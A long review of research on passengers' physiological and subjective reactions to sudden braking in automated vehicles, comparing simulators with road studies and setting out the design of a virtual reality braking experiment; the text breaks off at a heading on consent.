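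Designers also have to decide whether the car should speak at all. In the virtual ride by Hamid and colleagues, one version of the car announced every event immediately. The other spoke at once, waited 20 seconds or stayed silent, depending on how important the event was and what the passenger was doing. Passengers found the selective version more appropriate and much less disruptive, but trusted both equally. Silence is a poor choice after an emergency stop, however, because most users in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) wanted explanations for unusual situations such as emergency braking. They found the existing explanations minimal and repetitive, and wanted emotional support as well as facts.

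### Does an explanation calm the body?

An explanation that arrives after the car has braked cannot prevent the first reaction, because people begin to turn towards the source of a surprise long before they can read a message. It could still shorten the response that follows. Ngo and colleagues distinguish surprise, which passes quickly because the reason soon becomes clear, from confusion, in which the reason stays unclear and frustration may follow. A good explanation might turn confusion into surprise, and skin conductance and heart rate should then return to normal sooner.

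The Braunschweig data do not support this. The two groups had similar heart rates and skin conductance during the stop. During the detour, passengers who received a reason had larger skin conductance responses than the others (p = 0.034). This is the opposite of a calming effect, yet their well-being ratings were no lower. They may have been thinking about the message, since skin conductance rises with interest as well as with worry. The result could also be due to chance, because the thesis compares many measures.

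*Information vs situation* describes a virtual reality study with more encouraging results. The researchers recorded physiological signals and found that showing passengers a complete picture of the car's surroundings made the ride less stressful, although it took more mental effort to follow. Such a display works throughout the ride and may let passengers see a hazard before the car brakes. In the evidence so far, a message after the braking improved passengers' understanding and made them feel less insecure, but did not reduce their arousal.

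## Does a simulator produce the reactions of a real road?

Passengers in the Ulm study saw a cyclist but felt no braking. Those in Braunschweig did feel the car brake, but could not see why. Comparing the two studies cannot show how virtual reality changes passengers' reactions, because the events, sensors and people also differed. To find out, researchers would have to stage the same event in a simulator and in a real vehicle, and record the same signals in each.

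### Relative and absolute validity

A simulator has relative validity if effects go in the same direction as on the road, and absolute validity if they are also equal in size. Suppose researchers measure how much a gentle stop and a hard stop raise passengers' skin conductance, in microsiemens:

| Setting | Gentle stop | Hard stop | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | +0.2 | +0.8 | |
| Simulator A | +0.2 | +0.8 | Absolute |
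| Simulator B | +0.1 | +0.4 | Relative |
| Simulator C | 0 | 0 | Neither |

*Car drivers coping with hazardous events in real versus simulated situations* defines relative validity as agreement between simulator and road results after applying a scale factor, which is stricter than agreement in direction alone. For example, if a simulator halves every reaction, researchers who know this can double its results to predict reactions on the road. If only the direction agrees, a simulator can still show which of two braking styles passengers find more alarming, but not how alarming either would be on the road.

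Zou, O'Hern and colleagues, in *On-road Virtual Reality Autonomous Vehicle (VRAV) Simulator*, describe a 2017 comparison in which drivers took back control from an automated car faster on the road than in a simulator, although their behaviour in the two settings correlated strongly. The simulator was therefore useful for comparing drivers but overestimated how long they took to regain control.

A non-significant difference does not prove absolute validity. Suppose a stop raises heart rate by 5 beats a minute on the road and by 3 in a simulator, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from −3 to 7. The difference is not significant, but the interval includes 5, so the simulator could be missing the entire reaction. To show that two settings agree, researchers should decide beforehand how large a difference they would accept, such as 2 beats a minute, and collect enough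 data for the whole interval to fall within that limit.

### What a static simulator lacks

A static simulator applies no braking force to the body. On the road, the belt, the seat and the passenger's feet have to supply this force:

force = mass × deceleration = 75 kg × 7.85 m/s² ≈ 590 newtons

In a 0.8 g stop, the force on a 75-kilogram passenger equals the weight of a 60-kilogram object. The balance organs in the inner ear detect the change in speed.

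A static simulator also lacks the sudden pull of the seat belt across the chest, so it may produce few startle reflexes unless the researchers add a loud noise.

The simulator also removes the danger and other consequences of a real stop. On a road, the passenger may arrive late or the car may injure a cyclist. The vehicle behind may also run into the car, which gives the passenger a reason to look over their shoulder after a hard stop.

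Other methods restore some of what is missing:

| Setting | Braking force and belt load | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Static simulator | None | None |
| Sled, as in Graz | Brief but real | Almost none |
| Moving simulator | Partial | Almost none |
| VR headset in a moving car | Full | Real car, virtual hazard |
| Wizard of Oz car | Full | Real, but limited by safety precautions |

A moving simulator cannot reproduce a complete emergency stop because it runs out of room. To imitate a 0.5 g stop from 35 km/h by sliding, the cabin would have to accelerate backwards for two seconds. By then it would have travelled 9.6 metres and reached 35 km/h, and it would still need room to stop. Simulators can also tilt the cabin forward so that gravity pulls the passenger towards the belt. The pull along the seat, in g, equals the sine of the tilt angle, so a steady 0.5 g requires a tilt of 30 degrees and 0.8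 g requires 53 degrees. If the cabin tipped this far within a fraction of a second, passengers would feel as if it were falling over.

### A gym ball on a track and in a simulator

Researchers from Aix-Marseille University and the French carmaker PSA tested the same hazard in a real car and in a simulator with a moving cabin for *Car drivers coping with hazardous events in real versus simulated situations* (2021). Their 41 participants were drivers, not passengers. Twenty-eight drove a Citroën C3 around a private circuit, then drove a simulation of the same car and circuit a few weeks later. The other 13 drove only in the simulator.

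Each drive took about 20 minutes. Twice, when the driver was supposed to be driving at 60 km/h, a gym ball one metre across suddenly crossed the road just ahead. The team averaged each signal from 10 seconds before the car reached this point to 20 seconds after, and compared the average with that for the same stretch of the previous lap, without the ball. This is a better baseline than rest because people were driving then too.

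In normal driving, the two settings did not differ significantly in heart rate, breathing or skin conductance. Drivers turned the wheel more in the simulator, perhaps because it was harder to keep the car steady. When the ball appeared, the results diverged:

| Reaction to the ball | Real car | Simulator | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | Increased | Increased | Direction and approximate size |
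| Ratio of slow to fast heart rhythms | Rose at the first ball | Rose at the first ball | Direction and approximate size |
| Steering | 2.4° more | No clear increase | None |
| Heart rate | About 5 beats a minute higher | No clear increase | None |
| Breathing | Faster | No clear increase | None |
| Brief skin conductance responses | Larger | No clear increase | None |

The simulator thus reproduced much of the drivers' braking behaviour, but not their stress response. A carmaker using it to study braking could wrongly conclude that the hazard did not cause drivers any stress.

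The averages understate the reaction in the real car because 10 of the 30 seconds they cover came before the car reached the ball. If heart rate rose only afterwards, an average increase of 5 beats a minute over the full 30 seconds means an average increase of 7.5 beats a minute (5 × 30 / 20) over the last 20.

The size of the skin response is less clear, because the paper reports an increase of 0.3 in the results section, an increase of 2 in the abstract and a doubling in the discussion. The difference between simulated and real drives was significant for the 28 people who did both, but not when the team compared the real drives with those of the simulator-only group.

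The ratio of slow to fast heart rhythms is weak evidence that the simulator caused any stress. The slowest rhythms in the ratio take 25 seconds per cycle, so a 30-second window contains little more than one cycle. The ratio also stayed high on later laps without a ball. It may have risen because people had been driving for longer, which would have happened in both settings.

Drivers in the simulator probably showed no stress response because they knew a virtual ball could not hurt them or damage the car. Lack of motion cannot explain this, since the simulator's cabin moved. A real gym ball made drivers' hearts beat faster, even though it is not very dangerous.

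The order of the drives may have exaggerated the difference. The 28 people always drove the real car first, so the first ball in the simulator was the third they had seen. The team presented the two sessions as separate studies to keep the ball unexpected. The simulator-only group, who had never seen the ball before, also showed no clear stress response. However, heart rate in the simulator was about 4 beats a minute higher with the first ball than with the second, so there may have been a small initial reaction.

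Simulator sickness may also have affected heart rate. Overall sickness scores roughly tripled among the 28 participants during the simulated drive, and nausea alone can change heart rate. The drivers of the real car also steered more, but turning the wheel a few degrees takes too little effort to explain a difference of 5 beats a minute. Passengers neither steer nor brake, so the difference between simulator and road could be larger or smaller for them.

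A presence questionnaire would have been misleading on its own, because the 28 drivers rated the simulator about half a point higher than the real circuit on three of the six scales, including the feeling of being in the scene. The paper's abstract wrongly describes several presence scores as lower in the simulator. People can evidently feel present in a virtual scene without reacting to its dangers as if they were real. The moderate presence ratings from the Graz sled are therefore little evidence of whether its volunteers were frightened.

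Earlier comparisons of simulators and real vehicles have produced conflicting results. According to the paper's review, two experiments found that stressful events raised heart rate and skin conductance only in real vehicles, while a third found the same heart rates in both settings. Differences between the events could explain the conflict, because a simulator may reproduce the mental effort of driving in traffic better than the fear of a collision.

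### Passengers in simulators and real cars

Scharringa (2025), in *Perceived Comfort and Safety in Automated Driving based on Physiological Signals*, cites a 2019 experiment by Mühl and colleagues in which passengers rode in a simulator or a real car while either a human or an automated system drove. Passengers trusted the human more, and their skin conductance tended to be lower when the human drove.

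Mühl and colleagues reported a close relation between trust and skin conductance in both the simulator and real driving, whereas Scharringa describes the correlation in the same experiment as significant only in real driving. Both could be correct if the relation went in the same direction in the simulator but was weaker. That would support relative validity, but only for trust in who is driving, since the experiment compared drivers and driving styles rather than reactions to a sudden stop.

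Scharringa's master's thesis at Delft allows an indirect comparison with the moving simulator in Leuven. The thesis analyses a Wizard of Oz study that Siemens ran on a test track in Griesheim, Germany, with 32 passengers aged 18 to 82. Skin conductance data were usable for 31 of them. A professional driver took each passenger through five situations: a pedestrian in plain view, roadworks, a pedestrian behind an obstruction, a car cutting in, and following another car.

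Each passenger rode four laps, which alternated between calm and aggressive driving. In the two pedestrian situations, peak acceleration or braking was 0.15 to 0.2 g on calm laps and 0.5 to 0.6 g on aggressive ones. Electrodes on two fingers measured skin conductance, and passengers rated their comfort and safety after the situations.

Aggressive driving lowered the ratings and increased brief skin conductance responses. The correlation between driving style and the largest response was 0.65. Skin conductance also differed between calm and dynamic rides in the Leuven simulator, so it seems to respond to driving style in both settings. The sizes of the effects cannot be compared, because the speeds, routes and passengers differed.

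Within each driving style, the correlation between skin conductance and comfort largely disappeared. This can happen when both measures differ between driving styles. Suppose passengers average two skin responses and a comfort rating of 4.5 on calm laps, and five responses and a rating of 3 on aggressive laps. In the combined data, more skin responses go with less comfort. But on aggressive laps, passengers with six responses may be just as comfortable as those with four. Skin conductance can then help distinguish aggressive laps from calm ones without showing which passengers were less comfortable.

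Predictions from skin conductance show the same limitation. Scharringa's model distinguished calm from aggressive driving with 89 percent accuracy, even for people whose data had not been used to train it. But it predicted the exact comfort rating on a five-point scale only 30 percent of the time, while always choosing one common rating would have been right 39 percent of the time. Adjusting the model to each passenger with some of their own ratings raised its accuracy to 58 percent, though part of this gain could come from learning which rating the person usually gave.

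The results from the two settings also seem to differ on pedestrians. In the Leuven simulator, a crossing pedestrian doubled the loss of comfort in dynamic rides. On the Griesheim track, whether the pedestrian crossed or stood still made no significant difference. This is not a fair test of the simulator, because the comparison rides in Leuven had no pedestrian at all, while those in Griesheim had someone standing beside the road who might still step out. The Leuven researchers had also told participants that the car might hit the pedestrian.

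Age also complicates comparisons between studies. On the track, passengers aged 18 to 34 felt least safe and had the largest skin responses. If a simulator study recruits students and a road study recruits retired people, as in Bristol, their results could differ even if the simulator were perfect.

### Do passengers stay calmer than drivers?

Stressful driving raised heart rate much less in automated than in manual driving when Kerautret and colleagues combined the results of earlier studies. They expressed each effect as Hedges' *g*, which measures differences in standard deviations:

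*g* ≈ (average under high stress − average under low stress) / standard deviation

A small correction, which the formula leaves out, prevents small studies from exaggerating the effect.

| Driving | Comparisons | People | *g* for heart rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 22 | 457 | 0.47 | 0.16 to 0.77 |
| Fully automated | 3 | 44 | 0.09 | −0.33 to 0.51 |
| Real vehicle | 16 | 256 | 0.37 | 0.00 to 0.74 |
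| Simulator | 9 | 245 | 0.41 | 0.11 to 0.71 |

If the standard deviation is 10 beats a minute, stress raises heart rate by 4.7 beats a minute in manual driving and 0.9 in automated driving. But the interval for automated driving runs from a fall of 3.3 to a rise of 5.1, so passengers could react as strongly as drivers, and the difference between the two was not significant (p = 0.38).

The studies also exposed people to different kinds of stress. Drivers have to steer and make decisions in difficult traffic, which can raise their heart rate even if they are not afraid. Kerautret and colleagues suggest that the stressful events in automated driving may have been less demanding. They also mention trust in the vehicle and lower workload as possible reasons, and question whether heart rate is a suitable measure of stress in automated driving.

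Heart rate is a particularly doubtful measure of calm after sudden braking. It fell in both Chemnitz and Braunschweig, although passengers reported discomfort.

Measuring over a long period can also miss a brief reaction. Kerautret and colleagues classed stress exposures of less than ten minutes as short, but an emergency stop takes about two seconds. The small effect in automated driving therefore does not show that passengers stay calm when the car brakes hard.

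The similar effects in real vehicles and simulators are also weak evidence of validity, because the studies did not compare the same events. In a simulator, researchers can stage near-collisions that would be too dangerous on a road. If these are twice as stressful as the traffic in the road studies, but the simulator halves every reaction, the average effects will look equal. Kerautret and colleagues therefore recommend that validation studies use the same people, surroundings and hazards in both settings.

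### Wearing a VR headset in a moving car

Zou and colleagues at Monash University in Australia combined virtual hazards with real motion by putting passengers in a moving car, driven by a hidden person, and showing them a virtual street through a headset. The virtual street copied a one-kilometre stretch of real road, including its buildings and speed humps. The researchers used satellite positioning and a motion sensor to match the virtual car's movement to the real one's.

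The 28 participants experienced four versions of the ride, which took about two minutes in normal driving. Two were in the real car, with and without a headset, and two were in a laboratory, one with a headset and one with three screens. The researchers varied the order of the rides and spread them over two sessions a week apart.

| Average rating | Real car, no headset | Real car, headset | Laboratory, headset | Laboratory, screens |
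|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sense of physical space (maximum 5) | 3.90 | 3.63 | 3.49 | 2.76 |
| How natural the scene felt (maximum 5) | 4.55 | 4.01 | 3.85 | 3.35 |
| Arousal (maximum 10) | 3.60 | 4.32 | 4.71 | 3.03 |
| Sickness (maximum 78.5) | 4.1 | 9.8 | 14.5 | 5.9 |

The ratings allow a rough estimate of how much the motion helped people who wore a headset:

share of gap closed = (headset in car − headset in laboratory) / (no headset in car − headset in laboratory)

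The gap narrowed by 34 percent (0.14 / 0.41) for the sense of physical space and by 23 percent (0.16 / 0.70) for how natural the scene felt. The rest of the gap presumably remained because the headset still showed an artificial world. On a separate realism scale, 24 participants rated the headset almost the same in the car (7.3 out of 10) as in the laboratory (7.5).

These modest gains may understate the value of motion in an emergency. The ride was uneventful, and passengers felt a clear jolt in only a few places, including the speed humps, which they reported seeing in the headset and feeling in the car. Force is a much larger part of the experience in a hard stop.

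Participants reported higher arousal with the headset than without it, both in the car and in the laboratory, which could mask a reaction to braking. More people felt unwell with the headset, although sickness was mild on average. The headset's weight also adds to the load on the neck when the car brakes.

The virtual picture has to keep up with the car during hard braking. If it lags by 0.2 seconds in a 0.8 g stop, the virtual street moves past almost 6 km/h too fast (0.2 s × 7.85 m/s² ≈ 1.6 m/s). The passenger would feel the stop before seeing it, and might react to the mismatch rather than to the braking. Zou and colleagues found that the car's own speed readings, which arrived about ten times a second, were too slow to use.

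Safety also limits what researchers can add. The Monash team did not install a mock steering wheel because it would have covered the front passenger's airbag. A virtual cyclist is harmless, but the passenger is in a real car and cannot see the actual traffic, so an emergency stop with this equipment would need a closed track.

### Which stops should a simulator reproduce?

Robotaxis provide examples of the hard braking that simulators should imitate. In 2026, the news site TechCrunch reviewed injury records that employers had filed with the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration. According to SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*, the records for 2024 and 2025 include at least 24 injuries to people testing Waymo and Zoox vehicles. Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* reports that the injuries included sprains,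 back pain and whiplash, and that many involved hard braking or sudden changes of direction. Some had other causes, such as a steering wheel that turned quickly and caught a test driver's hand.

BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* dates 11 of the injuries to 2025 and links them to Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo. Aggressive braking caused most of them. One driver in Phoenix could not work for more than 150 days after an unexplained stop, and at least two other hard stops also had no clear reason. Zoox drivers described braking for debris that did not exist and stops in which the whole automated system shut down.

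The injury records are not enough to estimate how often passengers get hurt. They cover employees, who may spend whole working days in the vehicles, and the press accounts do not relate the injuries to the distance driven. Zoox described the injuries as minimal compared with the millions of miles its test fleet had covered. Test drivers also watch the road and know the car may brake suddenly, so a passenger who is reading might be less prepared for the same stop.

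The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had already investigated Zoox's braking. Its closing document, *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), reports that hard braking by the automated system contributed to four collisions. All four involved a vulnerable road user, a category that includes cyclists and pedestrians. Three caused injuries, but the document does not say who was injured. Zoox acknowledged that its software may have "braked unnecessarily hard". It updated the software in all affected vehicles by November 2024 and filed a recall in March 2025.

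The regulator accepted the company's evidence that the update had resolved these incidents. But according to SlashGear, Zoox test drivers told TechCrunch that modified Toyota Highlanders were still braking too hard in July 2026. It is unclear whether this also happens on rides with passengers.

NHTSA's earlier letter to Zoox, *Information Request ID PE24015-1* (2024), gives more precise conditions for an experiment. The regulator asked the company to count every braking event above 0.4 g and to report separately how many occurred with passengers on board. At that deceleration, a car travelling at 35 km/h stops in about 2.5 seconds and 12 metres. For each collision, NHTSA also requested the peak deceleration, the speed when braking began and a timeline starting 30 seconds earlier. Researchers need the same details to reproduce a stop in a simulator.

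In both collisions that prompted the letter, the car braked for another road user whose front end was not ahead of the car's. A passenger looking forward could easily have missed the cause. The Ulm cyclist and the Chemnitz truck were in front of the car, and the Bristol marshal walked into its path, so these experiments tested a different kind of emergency. The Braunschweig stop was more like those collisions because passengers saw no reason for it, but its deceleration is unknown.

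A static simulator is likely to underestimate reactions to stops without a visible cause even more than reactions to visible hazards. A virtual truck that fills the windscreen may frighten people even if their seat does not move. When a virtual car brakes for no visible reason, passengers see the street stop moving but do not feel the jolt that would alarm them in a real car.

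## How to design a virtual reality experiment on sudden braking

An emergency stop usually combines surprise, a visible danger and a jolt, so it is hard to tell which of these passengers are reacting to. In *Building Trust in Autonomous Vehicles*, Morra, Lamberti and colleagues (2019) gave passengers a 12-minute virtual ride in Turin with seven events, including a dog running into the road and a car jumping a red light. Skin responses rose at five of the events; in the other two, the car was already slowing down. Passengers' ratings of each event, including danger and surprise, explained about 80 percent of the variation in average skin response between events. But neither danger nor surprise had a significant effect of its own, probably because passengers found the dangerous events surprising too, which made the two effects hard to separate.

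To separate these causes, researchers have to vary them one at a time. Suppose a team builds an eight-minute virtual ride at 35 km/h in which the car makes one emergency stop for a cyclist. At 0.8 g, the stop takes about 1.2 seconds and 6 metres. The team should publish the full deceleration curve so that others can copy the stop, which they cannot do with the stops used in Ulm, Bristol and Braunschweig.

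### Four versions of the same ride

| Version | Warning | Cyclist | Seat moves | Comparison with the basic version shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | No | Yes | No | |
| Announced | Yes | Yes | No | Effect of surprise |
| Empty road | No | No | No | Effect of a visible threat |
| Moving seat | No | Yes | Yes | Effect of force |

Each version differs from the basic one in a single feature, but that feature can have side effects. A warning reduces surprise but can also alarm people. Van Elburg and colleagues describe a participant who, after a false warning about hitting a pedestrian, experienced a ride as more aggressive than an identical earlier one. A neutral announcement such as "The car will brake hard in 15 seconds" is less likely to alarm passengers. In the other versions, the same voice could name the next street, so that everyone hears a message at the same point in the ride.

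The Leuven simulator also shows how to create the empty road. Its scene consisted of separate virtual objects, so the researchers could delete the pedestrian and leave the rest unchanged. However, deleting the cyclist also removes the explanation for the stop. Passengers may be less frightened but more puzzled, and the two effects could cancel out in their skin conductance. Asking them afterwards why the car stopped, how dangerous it seemed and how surprised they were would help separate the two effects.

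The moving seat cannot reproduce the full force of the stop. A 6-degree tilt produces a pull of about 0.1 g, one eighth of the real force. A small difference in passengers' reactions between the moving and stationary seats would therefore not prove that force is unimportant. The seat's motors also make noise, so they should run in every version of the experiment.

*No stress--no whiplash* (2001) reports placebo collisions, staged with almost no force to test whether whiplash symptoms come from physical force or from anxiety and expectation. A braking experiment could include a similar control in which the seat vibrates and makes a noise but does not push the passenger forward.

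### Why a person can be surprised only once

After the first emergency stop, passengers know that another may follow. In *How predictability affects habituation to novelty*, people's surprise ratings were highest at the first exposure, then fell significantly in three of four conditions. *Age-Related Differences in Arm and Trunk Responses to First and Repeated Exposure* reports that the startle that may accompany a first loss of balance fades with repetition, so muscle responses can change too.

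Repeating the braking event can change the conclusion of an experiment. In *Effects of forward collision warning and repeated event exposure on emergency braking*, a collision warning had no effect on drivers the first time the car ahead braked, but a strong effect when the scenario was repeated. Researchers who averaged all the trials would overestimate how much the warning helps in a real emergency.

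Some comparisons remain valid when participants repeat a scenario. Engström, Ljung Aust and Viström found that drivers released the accelerator much sooner when they had seen the scenario before, but a memory task delayed the release by about 178 milliseconds regardless of repetition. In *Driver behaviour in unexpected critical events and in repeated exposures*, truck drivers largely kept the same steering style from an unexpected event to later repetitions. According to the paper, this is generally not true of braking.

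A strong reaction to a second sudden stop may reflect dread rather than surprise, because fear can persist after surprise fades. In *Reliability of repeated exposure to the human elevated plus-maze in virtual reality*, people reported more anxiety the second time they entered a virtual maze high above the ground. In *Car drivers coping with hazardous events in real versus simulated situations*, the gym ball on the French test circuit produced bodily reactions in the real car both times it appeared.

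Alternating the order of announced and unannounced stops does not remove the first stop's effect on the reaction to the second. Suppose an unannounced stop raises skin conductance by 0.5 microsiemens when it comes first, but by 0.3 after an announced stop. An announced stop raises it by 0.2 when it comes first, and by 0.3 after an unannounced stop has made the passenger nervous. Averaged over both orders, the increase is 0.40 for unannounced stops and 0.25 for announced ones, a difference of 0.15. If only each passenger's first stop is counted, the difference between the two kinds of stop is 0.30.

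The safest design assigns each person at random to one version and bases the main analysis on their first stop. *Awareness affects the response of human subjects* used this design to study whiplash, giving each of 66 people a single jolt under one of three awareness conditions. Researchers studying braking could add a second stop at the end of the ride to see how quickly reactions fade, but should analyse it separately. They should also ask participants not to tell later participants what happened.

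### Choosing a simulator

Three published systems could serve as starting points, but only two of them record bodily signals.

| System | Bodily signals | Motion | Synchronisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villanova | Wristband, eye tracker, brain sensor | Motion seat | Software aligns sensors with simulator events |
| Turin | Skin conductance at the fingers | Tilting seat | Analysis centred on programmed events |
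| Purdue | None | None | Software logs crossing times and paths |

*Simulation for All* (Azimi and Tavakoli, 2025) provides building instructions and free software for the Villanova system. The system links several simulators, so a real person could play the cyclist while another rides in the car. For this experiment a programmed cyclist is better, because a human would cross slightly differently each time. The computers exchange data over a local network, and Azimi and Tavakoli warn that delays and clock drift could become a problem over longer distances.

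The Turin simulator is closer to what the team needs, because participants sit in the front passenger seat of an automated car. When the simulator's seat tilts, the VR headset registers the tilt as a head movement and shifts the picture. Morra and colleagues corrected for this with a second tracker attached to the seat. The same tracker would let the team measure how far the head moves relative to the seat.

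The Purdue project *A Virtual Reality Framework to Measure Psychological and Physiological Responses* has a misleading title. The original plan was for volunteers to ride in a virtual self-driving car while sensors recorded their skin conductance, but the final report (Guo, Wan and colleagues, 2022) describes a program for studying pedestrians who cross in front of automated vehicles.

The program's template tool is still useful. When eight professionals tested the program, four made mistakes while entering 15 settings by hand, but only one made a mistake when using the tool to generate nine scenarios at once. The braking team should likewise generate all its versions from one template, because a small unintended difference in speed or timing could be mistaken for an effect of surprise.

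### Wristbands, electrodes and headsets

The Villanova system uses the EmbracePlus, the successor to the discontinued E4 wristband. Azimi and Tavakoli consider it particularly valuable for measuring stress in sudden events such as near-misses, but when Peeters and colleagues compared devices, it did not detect the increase in brief skin responses during a mild task.

Electrodes on the fingers or palm and an ECG on the chest are better suited to brief reactions than a wristband, and passengers in a laboratory sit still and can tolerate a few wires. Equipment faults can still cause data loss. Morra and colleagues used finger electrodes and lost the skin conductance data of 8 of their 38 participants this way.

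How often the headset records the eyes matters for measuring blinks. According to Azimi and Tavakoli, earlier models such as the Vive Pro Eye used in Ulm take 90 to 120 eye readings a second, while the Varjo XR-4 takes 200, or one every 5 milliseconds. The team should make sure it can replace a broken headset with the same model, because switching models during the study would alter both the eye data and the weight on participants' heads.

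A hand-tracking sensor mounted on the headset turns with the head, so it cannot detect hands in the lap when the passenger looks out of the side window. The missing data can then look like still hands. An ordinary camera beside the seat provides a backup. It is unclear how much the equipment itself changes behaviour. Wang, Tran and Tomitsch, in *Physiological Measurements in Automated Vehicle-Pedestrian Research*, reviewed nine studies and called for research on how comfortably people can wear sensors together with a VR headset.

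### From fitting the sensors to the end of the ride

Participants in *Detecting driver stress and hazard anticipation using real‐time cardiac measurement* were asked to avoid coffee, tea and sugar for two hours before the experiment, because these can affect heart rate. In the laboratory, participants wash their hands, and the researchers attach the electrodes to each participant's non-dominant hand.

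The team then needs two baselines. Morra and colleagues recorded one minute at rest and one minute with the headset on, and found that everyone's skin conductance was higher in VR. If researchers compared the emergency stop with the minute at rest, they would count the effect of wearing a headset as a reaction to braking.

A short practice ride lets the novelty of VR wear off. The main ride should include an ordinary stop at a red light before the emergency stop. This would show how heart rate changes when the car merely stands still, which the Braunschweig experiment did not establish.

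A few quiet minutes at the end of the session help to identify drift in skin conductance. If it keeps rising when nothing is happening, part of the earlier rise probably came from warmth or from the electrodes settling. *Tracking Driving Stressors through Multimodal Physiological Monitoring* (2025) used a recovery period in this way after a simulated drive with sudden braking and other stressful events.

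### Synchronising the clocks

A heart monitor that records too slowly can miss changes during braking, however fast the simulator records. In *TRUCE-AV* (2025), a dataset on trust in automated vehicles, the simulator took 120 readings a second but the heart monitor took only one. At that rate, the monitor would take only one or two readings during the whole emergency stop at 0.8 g. An ECG that stores the time of each heartbeat avoids this problem.

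Clocks also run at slightly different speeds. To correct for this, a researcher can tap the motion sensor on each device and press a key in the simulator at the same moment, once before the ride and once after it:

corrected time = device time since first tap × (simulator time between taps / device time between taps)

Suppose the taps are 1,200 seconds apart on the simulator's clock and 1,200.12 on the eye tracker's. After 900 seconds, the eye tracker is 0.09 seconds ahead. This difference hardly matters for skin conductance, but it is longer than the typical delay of a startle response in the neck.

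The team must also define when braking begins. It could use the moment when the deceleration in the picture first exceeds 0.05 g. The time of the software's braking command is a poor choice because the picture and the seat may respond to it with different delays. A light sensor on the headset's display and a motion sensor on the seat can measure both delays before the experiment starts. A separate marker should show when the cyclist became visible.

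### Time windows and movement errors

Each signal needs its own time window, because the body's reactions differ so much in speed.

| Signal | Time after braking begins | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Head and hands | 0–2 s | Largest movement relative to the seat |
| Pupil | 0–5 s | Largest widening, corrected for brightness |
| Skin conductance | Response starts at 1–4 s | Height of the response |
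| Heart rate | 0–15 s | Change in each second |
| Speech | 0–30 s | Time and content of first words |

For a startle blink, the window runs from 20 to 150 milliseconds after a sudden sound or jolt, not after the start of braking.

Wide analysis windows make it harder to time a reaction. In *Stress Evaluation in Simulated Autonomous and Manual Driving*, Zontone, Affanni and colleagues (2020) divided their recordings into 15-second blocks that started every five seconds. This suited their aim of labelling stretches of a drive as stressful or normal, but a brief reaction falls into three overlapping blocks, so the labels cannot show exactly when it began.

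The baseline for heart rate and pupil size should end before the announcement, or before the street name in the other versions. If it ran until the car braked, it would include the anticipation of the group that received the announcement. Placing the message 15 seconds before the stop also lets any skin response to it fade, since such responses last about ten seconds.

Errors caused by movement are hardest to remove when people react most strongly. Zontone and colleagues recorded skin potential, a voltage that changes with sweating, from both hands and gave more weight to the smoother signal. In an 18-minute test with one driver, this produced less error than using either hand alone. But the method assumes that only one hand moves at a time, and a startled passenger may move both at once.

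Participants kept their hands on their knees during the automated drives. This protects the electrode signal but suppresses the gestures that the Ulm team observed. As a compromise, researchers could ask participants to rest only the hand with the electrodes on an armrest and leave the other free. Whoever decides which recordings to discard should not know which version of the experiment each person experienced. Researchers should also report how many recordings they discarded from each group, because a moving seat may spoil more recordings than a stationary one.

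### One main measure

With five signals and three possible windows for each, the team could run 15 tests. If nothing had changed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be:

1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 54 percent

The team should choose one measure and one comparison and register them publicly before collecting data. A good choice is the height of the first skin conductance response that begins 1 to 4 seconds after braking, compared between the basic and announced versions. People with no response should count as zero, because leaving them out would hide any difference in how many people reacted. Other results can still suggest ideas for later experiments.

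### How many people?

The Bristol pod provides a starting point, because its passengers experienced both an unexpected and a planned stop. The effect size *d*z is the average difference between two conditions divided by the standard deviation of people's individual differences. The corrected F value of 6.2 from 30 people in *Effects of an Unexpected and Expected Event on Older Adults’ Autonomic Arousal* gives:

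*d*z = √(6.2 / 30) ≈ 0.45

For an 80 percent chance of detecting this effect at the usual 5 percent threshold, the number of usable recordings is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*z² + 2 ≈ 40

In Braunschweig, 38 percent of the heart recordings failed. At that rate, the team would have to recruit about 65 people (40 / 0.62) to get 40 usable heart recordings. They would probably need fewer people for skin conductance, because those recordings failed for only about 20 percent of participants in Bristol, Braunschweig and Turin.

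These numbers apply only if each person experiences both kinds of stop. Using separate groups keeps the unexpected stop surprising but requires more people, because stable differences between individuals no longer cancel out. In Bristol, the two stops differed by 0.36 on the z-score scale, and individual changes at the unexpected stop had a standard deviation of about 0.54. If changes at the planned stop varied as much, the difference between separate groups would be 0.36 / 0.54 ≈ 0.67 standard deviations. Detecting it would take about 36 people with usable data per group.

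| Design | Usable people | Recruits if 20% fail | Recruits if 38% fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same people, both stops | 40 | 50 | 65 |
| Two groups | 72 | 90 | 117 |
| Four groups | 144 | 180 | 233 |

A team with limited money should run only the basic and announced versions, because four small groups would probably leave all three questions unanswered. Testing whether force matters more when passengers see no reason for the braking costs even more, since it requires an extra version with an empty road and a moving seat, and about twice as many people per group to detect a difference of the same size.

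These sample sizes may still be too low, because small studies often overestimate effects. With 30 people, a result is significant only if *d*z is at least 0.37. If the true value were 0.25, any significant result in the expected direction would overestimate it by at least about half. Planning for a *d*z of 0.30 instead of 0.45 raises the number of participants with usable data needed in the first design from 40 to about 89. The Bristol passengers were also mostly over 60, and they rode in a real vehicle, which may produce stronger reactions than a simulator.

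### Simulator sickness

Motion sickness reduces the number of usable participants and can distort the results of those who stay. The heart-rate study that banned coffee lost 5 of its 34 drivers to motion sickness and 2 more to poor recordings. Morra and colleagues excluded one of 39 volunteers for sickness, which they expected to bias the bodily signals. Van Elburg and colleagues note that skin conductance responds to motion sickness as well as to feeling unsafe.

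Azimi and Tavakoli explain that a moving seat can reduce sickness if its movements match the picture. Passengers in the stationary versions may therefore feel more nauseous, which could raise their arousal and hide the effect of force. The team should ask about symptoms before and after the ride and compare the groups. *TRUCE-AV* used an 11-point misery scale after each drive, which takes a few seconds to answer. The team should decide in advance which score ends the ride and which excludes a recording.

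### Consent without spoiling the surprise

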